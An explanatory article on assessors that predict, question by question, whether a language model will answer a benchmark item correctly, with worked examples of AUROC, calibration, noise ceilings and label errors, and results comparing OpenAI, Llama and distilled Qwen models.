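# How well can a language model's failures be predicted, question by question, across model sizes and families?

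## What it means to predict success on a single question

An assessor is a statistical predictor that estimates, before a language model answers a question, how likely the model is to get it right. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually summarise a model's quality as the percentage of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model that scores 80% fails a fifth of the questions, but nobody can tell from the score alone which ones.

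*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate the gap between predicting an overall score and predicting success on a single question. The model scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils. Someone who knows only that figure has to forecast a 0.798 chance of success on every problem, easy or hard. This works tolerably well for estimating the total over a large batch of similar problems, but it can't identify which problems the model is more likely to get wrong.

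People can plan around failures they can predict. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing assessors, describes two hypothetical driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. The first is safer because its driver knows when to take the wheel. Similarly, a good forecast of a language model's failures lets the user withhold a question, pass it to a stronger model or check the answer by hand.

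Researchers in this area call the model under study the subject model, and each question, prompt or task an instance.

### How to build an assessor

In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) set out the five-step procedure for a single subject model.

1. Run the subject model on a large set of questions that have known answers.
2. Grade each output, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For short answers an exact match with the known answer will do. For longer ones the grader can look for the right answer inside the output, or ask another language model to judge.
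3. Describe each question by a list of numbers, its features. The known answer must not enter into them, since in real use nobody has it.
4. Train a classifier to predict the 1s and 0s from the features.
5. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in its training.

In symbols, let $p_i$ be the text of question $i$, $f(p_i)$ its features, $z_i$ the recorded 1 or 0, and $h_\varphi$ a classifier with adjustable parameters $\varphi$. Training means choosing the parameters that make this sum as small as possible over the training questions:

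$$\sum_{i} \ell\big(h_\varphi(f(p_i)),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to what happened. The penalty for a forecast of 0.9 is then about 0.1 if the subject model succeeds and about 2.3 if it fails, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

The builder divides the graded questions into three parts: one to fit the assessor's parameters, one to choose between versions of the assessor, and one for the final test. The test part stands in for real use, where nobody has yet run the subject model on the question. Only the assessor is trained, and the subject model does not change. So if a developer replaces the subject model with a new version, users are left with an assessor for a model they no longer run.

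### What an assessor can take as input

Published assessors differ mostly in step 3. The most common features are text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a separate program computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Roughly speaking, an assessor built on embeddings therefore predicts that the subject model will probably fail on a question if it failed on similar ones. It is unclear how much the choice of embedding matters. In the 2024 study, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that OpenAI's embeddings beat simpler ones on familiar kinds of question. Their subject models included OpenAI's, up to a GPT-4 version of January 2024. In *PredictaBoard*, which covered 41 subject models up to GPT-4o, Pacchiardi and colleagues found no embedding that was consistently best.

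One can also fine-tune a small language model instead of using a fixed embedding of the text. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the graded results until it can read a question and output a probability of success. This takes more compute than using an embedding. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and needed about 300 hours on one graphics processor for each subject model.

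The proposed method uses demand levels. GPT-4o reads each question alongside 18 written rubrics and rates, from 0 to 5, how much the question requires of each ability or kind of knowledge. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved behind her back might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Training a classifier on these numbers took four seconds per subject model, not counting the time spent rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales. One clear advantage of the ratings over embeddings is that a person can read them to see why a forecast was low.

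The remaining source of input is the subject model itself. As it processes a question, its layers compute large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outsiders. It also requires running the model on the question, but the model does not have to generate an answer.

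That last condition distinguishes an assessor from a checker. A checker, or verifier, reads the answer and judges whether to trust it. The traditional version uses the subject model's own confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to the words it produced, and discards any answer that falls below a threshold. A checker has more information than an assessor. If a model sets up a calculation correctly and then drops a minus sign, a checker can find the error in the answer, even though the question may have contained no sign that the model would make it.

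*PredictaBoard* bars assessors from using the subject model's output. Predicting success before the model answers avoids running a large model on questions that it will predictably fail. It also prevents a model that has learned to write persuasive wrong answers from influencing the assessor's prediction with them. The second reason seems more important wherever a mistake would do more harm than the wasted computing time.

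### Ranking the questions and getting the probabilities right

A forecast can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well the assessor ranks the questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed success rates. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the model should correctly answer about 70% of the questions that received a forecast near 0.7.

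The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the assessor tends to give failures higher forecasts than successes.

Take six invented questions, of which the subject model gets three right, and two assessors.

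| Question | Result | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Three successes and three failures make nine success-failure pairs. Assessor A scores questions 1 (0.90) and 2 (0.80) above all three failures, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. It scores question 4 (0.60) above questions 5 and 6 but below question 3, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

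Assessor B ranks the six questions in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.89. But its probabilities average 96.5%, which is far too high because the model answers only half the questions correctly. Anyone relying on those probabilities would trust all six answers, including the three wrong ones.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on this. Sort the forecasts into bins, commonly ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). In each bin, take the difference between the average forecast and the share of questions that the model got right. Then average these differences, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of questions it holds:

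$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\,\big|$$

All six of B's forecasts fall in the top bin, so its ECE is 0.965 − 0.5 = 0.465. Assessor A's ECE would mean little, because almost every question is alone in its bin, where the success rate can only be 0 or 1. Judging calibration requires hundreds of questions.

The opposite fault is just as easy to produce. An assessor that forecasts 0.5 for all six questions has an ECE of zero, and its AUROC is 0.5, since tied pairs count as half. This is the position of anyone who uses a benchmark average as a forecast for single questions. (Some measures, such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and result, mix the two qualities together.)

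Real assessors can also rank questions about equally well but differ in calibration. Zhou and colleagues compared their assessors on 15 subject models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its o1 and a set of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with nothing newer. The average AUROC was almost the same with demand levels (0.839) as with the fine-tuned Llama model (0.840), but demand levels gave better calibration, with an average ECE of 0.011 against 0.043. A good ranking is enough for a firm that wants staff to review the riskiest tenth of its questions, but a firm that accepts an answer only when the chance of success exceeds 95% also needs accurate probabilities. Bad calibration is easier to fix, because a correction fitted on fresh graded questions can stretch or shrink the probabilities without reversing the order of any two questions. Such a correction can't fix a bad ranking, since it leaves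 the order unchanged.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Both measures depend heavily on where the test questions come from. An in-distribution test uses the same kinds of question that the assessor trained on, typically a random share of the same benchmarks. An out-of-distribution test uses tasks or whole benchmarks that the assessor did not train on. This is closer to what most users face, since their questions do not come from a benchmark.

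The gap between the two can be very large. For the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the average AUROC of the embedding-based assessor was 0.81 in distribution, 0.74 on withheld tasks and 0.48 on withheld benchmarks, which is slightly worse than guessing. With demand levels the corresponding figures were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75. (These are the preprint's numbers; Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page lists a journal version in *Nature* for April 2026.)

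Such a drop shows that one particular assessor failed, but showing that no assessor could have succeeded takes much more evidence. In the comparison between embeddings and demand levels, one assessor lost nearly all its power to discriminate while the other kept most of it, even though the subject models and withheld benchmarks were the same. This result is at least partial evidence against the interpretation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose assessors in the 2024 study also did much worse out of distribution. They took the drop as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict.

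### Where the idea came from

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the concept of an assessor, a separate model trained on test results to predict how an AI system will perform. The system itself is not trained on the test set. The paper defines the assessor as $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, the probability of result $r$ for a system with profile $\pi$ in situation $\mu$, and proposes that every AI system in use should have its own assessor. Because the system's profile is an input, a single assessor can in principle cover many systems.

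*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied this to language models. The task was data wrangling, which means converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar data into one standard format. The subject models were four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 of Google's BIG-G models, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The assessor was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote, though later accounts sometimes describe it as a smaller language model. Its inputs were the size and type of the subject model and yes-or-no facts about the text, such as whether it contains an "@" or starts with a digit.

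The 26 models answered the same questions, so the random split of step 5 would have leaked information. The forest could have trained on one model's result for a question and been tested on another model's result for the same question. The researchers therefore kept all records of each question on the same side of the split.

On the GPT-3 results, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence, which is available only after the model has answered. Forecasting in advance was therefore nearly as good on this task. Rejecting every question with a forecast below 1% would have cancelled about 22% of the runs and avoided 46% of the failures, while losing fewer than 2% of the correct answers. However, these forecasts were poorly calibrated, since 226 of the 5,340 results that the forest rated below 1% were successes, which is about 4%.

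An AUROC above 0.9 is probably less impressive than it sounds. The prompts in the records contained between zero and ten worked examples, and in earlier work the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy had risen from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten. A forest that used little more than the number of examples would already have ranked the results fairly well. Differences between the subject models also helped. When Zhou and colleagues removed the information that identified the model or its size, the AUROC over all the records fell from about 0.92 to about 0.87. The yes-or-no features suited data wrangling and little else, and the experiment included no model later than GPT-3 and BIG-G.

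How widely the idea applies beyond that case depends on whether failures become harder to predict as models grow more capable, whether an assessor built for one model works for another or each new release needs its own, and which kinds of task have failures that are hardest to predict.

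## Why scores for weak and strong models are hard to compare

The common scores for assessors depend partly on how often the model succeeds, how easily it can guess the right answer and how many answer keys are wrong. Two equally good assessors, one for a weak model and one for a strong model, can therefore get quite different scores on the same questions. If we compare those scores to find out whether failures become harder to predict as models grow more capable, any difference we measure may come from the test.

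### The Brier score favours extreme accuracy

The Brier score averages squared errors, so lower is better. Take an assessor that knows only the model's accuracy, $q$, and forecasts $q$ for every question. Each success costs it $(1-q)^2$ and each failure costs it $q^2$, so its average is

$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q)$$

This comes to 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, 0.09 at either 90% or 10% accuracy, and 0.03 at 97%. A model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds therefore looks predictable, even though the assessor can't distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

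A model's success rate can affect the Brier score more than the quality of the forecasts does. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a medical example. If a patient's true risk is 0.1, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected score 0.01 worse than a correct forecast. If the true risk is instead 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 is exactly right, but its expected score is 0.07 worse than that of a correct forecast at a risk of 0.1. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts for one population scored 0.168, which is worse than the 0.064 scored by forecasts with a bias of 0.1 for another population. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within one population. Changing the subject model amounts to changing the population, even if the questions stay the same, because each question then has a new probability of success.

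The simplest correction is the scaled Brier score, which divides the score by $q(1-q)$ and subtracts the result from 1. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends it for comparing values across different base rates. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a correction that Robert Winkler published in 1994. For a forecast $a$, a question earns

$$\frac{(1-q)^2-(1-a)^2}{d}\ \text{ if the model succeeds,}\qquad \frac{q^2-a^2}{d}\ \text{ if it fails,}$$

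where $d$ is $q^2$ for forecasts up to $q$ and $(1-q)^2$ for forecasts above it. Averaged over the test, a perfect assessor gets 1, an assessor that always forecasts $q$ gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Winkler's score has the same zero point for every model, but it can be erratic for strong ones. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and the assessor gives it a 0.99 chance of answering a question correctly. A success scores 0.89 and a failure scores −43.6, so one failure cancels 49 successes. With only a few dozen failures in the test, the average can depend on a handful of questions.

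AUROC avoids the base-rate problem because it only compares successes with failures, so copying every failure ten times would leave it unchanged. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1, whatever the model's accuracy. But no assessor can reach 1 if some of the model's results are due to chance, and the highest achievable AUROC differs from model to model. Pacchiardi and colleagues' conclusion that AUROC can "seamlessly" compare assessors for models of different accuracy therefore seems too strong.

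### The noise ceiling and lucky guesses

The noise ceiling is the highest AUROC that any assessor could reach on a given test. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove a formula for it:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(1-\eta'),\ \eta'(1-\eta)\}\big]}{2q(1-q)}$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are the model's chances of success on two randomly chosen questions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The best possible assessor ranks questions by these chances. It still misorders a pair when the model fails the question it was more likely to get right and answers the other correctly. The minimum in the formula is the probability of this happening. The denominator is the probability that a pair contains one success and one failure, since AUROC ignores all other pairs.

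Zhou and colleagues list several things that can lower the best score an assessor could get, including lucky guesses, memorised test questions, imperfect graders and randomness in the model's output. They think their own assessors are better than their scores indicate, because a correct forecast can be marked wrong when the grader makes a mistake.

The effect of guessing is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model always answers some four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, and the assessor identifies exactly which questions are in each group. If the first group is 10% of the questions, the model also guesses a quarter of the remaining 90% correctly, so it gets 32.5% right. Only 30.8% of its correct answers come from the first group. The assessor ranks those above every failure, but it cannot separate correct guesses from wrong ones, so each pair of a correct guess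 and a wrong one counts as half. Its AUROC is 0.308 + 0.692/2, or 0.65. If the first group is 80% of the questions, the same calculation gives 0.97.

| Answers the model knows | Accuracy with four options | Ceiling with four options | Ceiling with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 47.5% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these assessors have complete information about the model's knowledge, yet a study that used four-option questions could still report that failures become far more predictable as models improve. More options reduce the effect but don't remove it. A model with 11% accuracy on ten-option questions is barely above chance, and the highest AUROC an assessor could reach for it is 0.55. *PredictaBoard* uses questions with up to ten options and found the highest AUROCs for accurate models, but guessing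 alone would push the results in that direction.

The ceiling also depends on what information the assessor has. Some models always give the same answer to the same question. An assessor that could reproduce such a model's computation could predict which of its guesses succeed, but one that has only the text of the question could not. Estimating the ceiling by running the model again and counting successes is therefore risky. With a single run, every estimated probability is 0 or 1, which puts the estimated ceiling at 1.

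Ushio and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their method on 10,000 artificial data points. Overconfident or underconfident probabilities produced errors about ten times the width of the confidence interval, and correcting the probabilities against actual outcomes removed most of the error. Their real data came from image and text classification and peer review, so the method may not work as well for language models' failures.

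### Tests that are too easy for the stronger model

Guessing makes strong models look more predictable. A shortage of hard questions does the opposite.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A weaker model answers 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, while a stronger model answers 99% and 70% correctly. Each assessor is given its model's two success rates, and nothing distinguishes the questions within a group.

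The weaker model has 100 successes and 100 failures, which make 10,000 success-failure pairs. The assessor orders 8,100 correctly and 100 wrongly, and the other 1,800 are ties that count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. The stronger model has 169 successes and 31 failures, which make 5,239 pairs. The assessor orders 2,970 correctly and 70 wrongly, and the other 2,199 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.78.

Nearly all of the stronger model's failures are on the hard questions, but so are many of its successes. Adding another 100 questions that this model gets right only 10% of the time would raise the ceiling from 0.78 to 0.91, even though the model and the assessor's knowledge of the original questions would be unchanged.

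Medical statisticians have long studied the same effect under the name case mix, meaning how varied the patients in a sample are. They usually call AUROC the c-statistic. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated patients whose risk depended on a single measurement, then fitted a prediction model in one population and tested it in another. When the new patients were less varied but the measurement affected risk in the same way, the median AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

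In another of their simulations, the new patients were more varied and the measurement had a weaker effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it should have reached 0.96 if the model's forecasts were still right. The wider range of patients hid the fact that the forecasts were wrong. So an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that an assessor works as well as before.

The figure of 0.96 is a model-based c-statistic, which could also be used for assessors. The procedure assumes the forecasts for the new test are correct, simulates results from them at least 100 times and calculates the AUROC of those results. If the real AUROC is close to the simulated one, the mix of questions explains its value, but if it is much lower, the forecasts are inaccurate.

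Nieboer and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death after a head injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the data used to build it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of those studies, the real AUROC was 0.68 and the simulated one was 0.69, so the narrower range of patients explained most of the drop. In another, the real AUROC was 0.69 and the simulated one was 0.74, which suggested that the forecasts were bad. The comparison can't detect missing information, though, because an assessor that gives every question the same forecast has a real and a simulated AUROC of 0.5.

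### Pooling easy and hard tasks

If the easy questions are all arithmetic and the hard ones are all crossword clues, the assessor can get its score of 0.90 on the weaker model just by recognising the type of question. Its AUROC is only 0.5 within each type, but the overall score is high because 82% of the success-failure pairs match an arithmetic question with a crossword clue.

Knowing that a model is bad at crosswords is useful, and it may be enough for someone who sends the model a mixture of requests. But this assessor would not help a user whose questions are all crossword clues.

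Pooling also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a much stronger model gets 99% of the arithmetic and 97% of the crosswords right. The assessor that recognises the type of question is still just as good at telling the tasks apart, but its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.63 because the model's success rates on the two tasks are closer together. For the same reason, a test on a single withheld task can produce a much lower AUROC than a test on a mixture, even if the assessor could never predict anything within a task.

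Pooling records from several subject models has a similar effect, because an assessor can score well by learning which models are strong. This happened to some extent in the early data-wrangling experiment with GPT-3 and BIG-G.

### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks contain mistakes, which distort the scores of strong models the most. Suppose 2% of the answer keys, spread randomly across the questions, are wrong, so the grader marks correct answers to those questions as failures. Suppose also that the assessor has an AUROC of 0.9 on the model's real failures.

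For a model that is truly right half the time, wrong answer keys add 1 false failure for every 50 real ones, and the measured AUROC falls slightly, to 0.89. A model that is truly right 97% of the time has 30 real failures per 1,000 questions, and wrong answer keys add about 19 false ones. The assessor should rank those 19 no differently from the successes, since the model answered them correctly, so its measured AUROC is 0.74. Even an assessor that predicted every real failure would score only 0.80.

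A general relation lies behind these figures. Let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded successes that were really failures, and $\beta$ the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true AUROC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses the same relation in reverse, to recover the true value from labels deliberately scrambled for privacy. The numbers above are for $\alpha = 0$, and allowing errors in both directions changes them very little.

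A simpler rule can underestimate how much wrong labels lower AUROC when successes far outnumber failures. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the expected change in AUROC due to random label errors as the share of wrong labels times $|2A-1|$, where $A$ is the true AUROC, assuming equal numbers of successes and failures. With 2% of labels wrong and a true AUROC of 0.9, the rule gives a loss of 0.016. For the model with 97% accuracy, the loss is about 0.16.

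Error rates above 2% are common. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, contain errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models as of January 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The paper's text gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its count of revisions is 27 out of 300 questions, or 9%. These counts are lower bounds because the method misses a bad question if every model agrees with its key.

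On most of the 15 benchmarks, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' recorded failures. If exactly half of the recorded failures are false and the false failures are spread at random, a perfect assessor has a measured AUROC of 0.75, and an assessor with a true AUROC of 0.9 has a measured one of 0.70. Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures among the false ones, so the last few per cent of errors are not all noise. But an assessor trained and tested on the original labels is partly learning to predict something other than the model's mistakes.

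Errors probably do not fall at random. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found errors in 57% of the virology questions it reviewed. An assessor could learn that recorded failures are common in virology and rank those questions low. This would raise its AUROC because it would be predicting bad answer keys. For checkers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes grading errors that are independent of the score under test from those correlated with it.

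Longer answers have no simple answer key, so their scores also depend on the choice of grader. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports substantial disagreement between graders that count overlapping words and graders that are language models. It also reports that the choice of grader could improve a particular method's ranking.

### Too few failures to measure

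A strong model also leaves less evidence. Suppose an assessor's true AUROC is 0.8 and its scores for successes and for failures form two bell curves of equal width. The standard error of the measured AUROC is then roughly

$$\sqrt{0.047\left(\frac{1}{\text{successes}}+\frac{1}{\text{failures}}\right)}$$

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80. With 500 successes and 500 failures, the standard error is 0.014, so the measured value would usually fall between 0.77 and 0.83. For a stronger model with 970 successes and 30 failures, the standard error is 0.040, and the range widens to between 0.72 and 0.88. The 970 successes hardly help, because the standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Measuring the stronger model's AUROC as precisely would take about 8,600 questions instead of 1,000.

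Estimates of the noise ceiling have the same problem. Ushio and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)n}$ for $n$ questions, which is nearly three times as wide at 97% accuracy as at 50%. Correcting a strong model's AUROC for its ceiling may therefore add almost as much uncertainty as it removes.

### What a fair comparison must report

Guessing lowers the AUROC of weak models, while easy tests and wrong answer keys lower the AUROC of strong ones, so these effects bias a comparison in opposite directions. Two AUROCs alone don't show which effect is larger, so a fair comparison must report each model's accuracy and number of failures as well. It also needs a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC between the models, which researchers can get by repeatedly resampling the shared questions and recalculating both AUROCs.

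The report should give the AUROC within each task next to the pooled figure. If two models differ only in the pooled figure, the reason may be that one model's success rates vary more from task to task. The report should also state how many options the questions have and preferably include some questions that require a written answer, where a lucky guess is much less likely. It also needs questions that the stronger model usually fails, because without them a low AUROC could mean only that the test was too easy.

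Researchers should estimate the noise ceiling separately for each model and state the assumptions behind each estimate. An AUROC of 0.75 is close to the best achievable score if the ceiling is 0.78, but far below it if the ceiling is 0.97. A model-based c-statistic would help show whether a drop in AUROC on new questions comes from the questions or from bad forecasts, but a calibration measure is still necessary.

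Checking the answer keys takes less work for strong models because they have fewer recorded failures to read. In the example with 2% wrong keys, the model with 97% accuracy has about 49 recorded failures per 1,000 questions. One person could read them all in a day or two, and removing the 19 false ones would raise the measured AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.9.

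## Whether failures become harder to predict as models grow more capable

Among models released up to January 2025, more accurate models mostly had more predictable failures when the test questions came from benchmarks the assessor had trained on. On unfamiliar benchmarks, this held only for models that answer more or less directly. Failures of reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, were hard to predict on those benchmarks regardless of the models' accuracy.

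The most detailed evidence comes from the demand-level study by Zhou and colleagues.

### Familiar benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks that include law-school admission tests, chemistry, medical calculations and date arithmetic. They call the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They studied 15 models from three families: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta, and four distilled Qwen models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1.

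The researchers trained three question-only assessors for each subject model. One was the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The other two were random forests, one using the demand levels and the guessing rating, and the other using the average of the question's word embeddings. For the in-distribution test, they split the questions into ten parts and left each part out of training in turn.

These are the AUROCs of the demand-level assessor:

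| Subject model | Accuracy | Familiar benchmarks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.694 |
| Davinci-002 | 16% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.718 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
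| **Llama 3** | | | | |
| 1B | 22% | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| 3B | 38% | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.778 |
| 11B | 46% | 0.820 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| 90B | 65% | 0.860 | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| 405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| **Distilled Qwen (all reasoning)** | | | | |
| 1.5B | 35% | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| 7B | 56% | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.676 |
| 14B | 70% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| 32B | 75% | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

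On familiar benchmarks, AUROC rises with every increase in size in the Llama and Qwen families. OpenAI's models rise to a peak at GPT-4o and then fall slightly. The *Nature* version hardly changes this. In its supplement, Zhou and colleagues give 0.881 for GPT-4o and an average of 0.838 for all the models, both within 0.001 of the preprint. (The average gives more weight to accurate models. A plain average of the preprint's figures would be 0.825.)

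The 0.029 fall in AUROC from GPT-4o to o1 is probably not due to chance. GPT-4o failed about 4,600 of the questions and o1 about 2,500, enough to keep the standard error of each AUROC at or below roughly 0.005. The fall from Babbage to Davinci is only 0.012 and could easily be due to chance.

Davinci also shows that a larger model isn't necessarily more capable. It has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Babbage, but it got only 16% of the questions right and was no more predictable than Babbage. Llama 3B is far smaller but has higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the oldest models score low because the battery has few questions easy enough for them, and because their developers never trained them to follow instructions, so they often repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem.

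Guessing should account for some of the rise in AUROC, because guessing lowers the noise ceiling most for weak models. Question format clearly matters. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues test an assessor that uses only ratings of how hard the answer is to guess, how unusual the question is, and how much work it contains. This assessor reached an AUROC of 0.809 for GPT-4o, not far below the result with the full set of ratings. Across the Llama family, the three-rating assessor's AUROC rose from 0.707 for the 1B model to 0.799 for the 405B model.

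The score of an assessor without those three ratings also rose across the Llama family, from 0.771 to 0.859, so the trend does not depend on giving the assessor those ratings. But removing them does not remove lucky guesses from the results, and some of the other ratings may partly replace the missing ones. A comparison restricted to questions with written answers would be a better test.

GPT-4o's role in rating the questions doesn't explain why it was the most predictable model. Its ratings might reflect what is difficult for GPT-4o in particular, but it remained the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings by DeepSeek-V3 (0.876) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.847). It was also the most predictable for the word-embedding assessor, which uses no ratings.

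### Unfamiliar benchmarks

Withholding whole tasks from training lowers most of the scores a little but doesn't change the pattern. The pattern no longer holds when whole benchmarks are withheld. GPT-4o still has an AUROC of 0.826, but o1 drops to 0.710, about the same as Llama 1B.

Among the nine non-reasoning models, ranking by AUROC on withheld benchmarks gives almost exactly the same order as ranking by accuracy, with AUROC rising from 0.694 for Babbage to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The six reasoning models all have AUROCs between 0.676 and 0.728, although their accuracies range from 35% to 84%. AUROC is lower on withheld benchmarks than on familiar ones, by 0.08 to 0.14 for the reasoning models and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the others.

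The choice of assessor matters just as much. One way to summarise the relation is a rank correlation, which is 1 if ordering the 15 models by AUROC gives the same order as sorting them by accuracy, −1 if it gives the reverse order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The figures published by Zhou and colleagues give these values:

| Assessor | Familiar benchmarks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
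|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Word embeddings | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

From the same 15 models and questions, one could therefore conclude that more capable models are more predictable, that capability makes little difference, or that more capable models are much less predictable. With word embeddings, AUROC on withheld benchmarks fell from 0.689 for Babbage to 0.404 for o1 and 0.389 for Llama 405B, but the fine-tuned assessor scored 0.704 for o1 and 0.712 for Llama 405B.

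Zhou and colleagues suggest that the embedding and fine-tuned assessors overfit to accidental properties of the training questions that do not carry over to new ones.

The test procedure may also help push AUROC below 0.5. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 30 of 100 on another, and the assessor always forecasts the model's average on the benchmark it trained on. It then forecasts 0.3 for every question on the easy benchmark and 0.9 for every question on the hard one. Pooling all 200 forecasts gives an AUROC of 0.19, even though the AUROC within each benchmark is 0.5. With 20 benchmarks, the training averages would be much closer together, but AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a weaker form of the effect could remain. Calculating AUROC separately for each withheld benchmark would remove it.

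The six reasoning models and the nine others were also tested on only 20 benchmarks. The small standard errors above are calculated as if each question were separate evidence about the model. The uncertainty is larger on withheld benchmarks, since two or three unusual benchmarks could shift several models' scores together.

### Too few hard questions or less regular failures

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drop on withheld benchmarks. First, many of the benchmarks require quite different combinations of abilities, so the training questions do not cover everything a withheld benchmark tests. Second, the battery has too few extremely difficult questions to challenge models such as o1. Even on questions rated 5, the top of the scale, the best models succeed fairly often.

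Familiar benchmarks do contain few questions that are hard for o1. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues reports that the assessor gave only 382 questions on these benchmarks less than a 30% chance of success for o1, compared with 2,463 for GPT-4o. As the earlier example with easy and hard questions showed, a shortage like this can lower AUROC even when the assessor's information is just as good.

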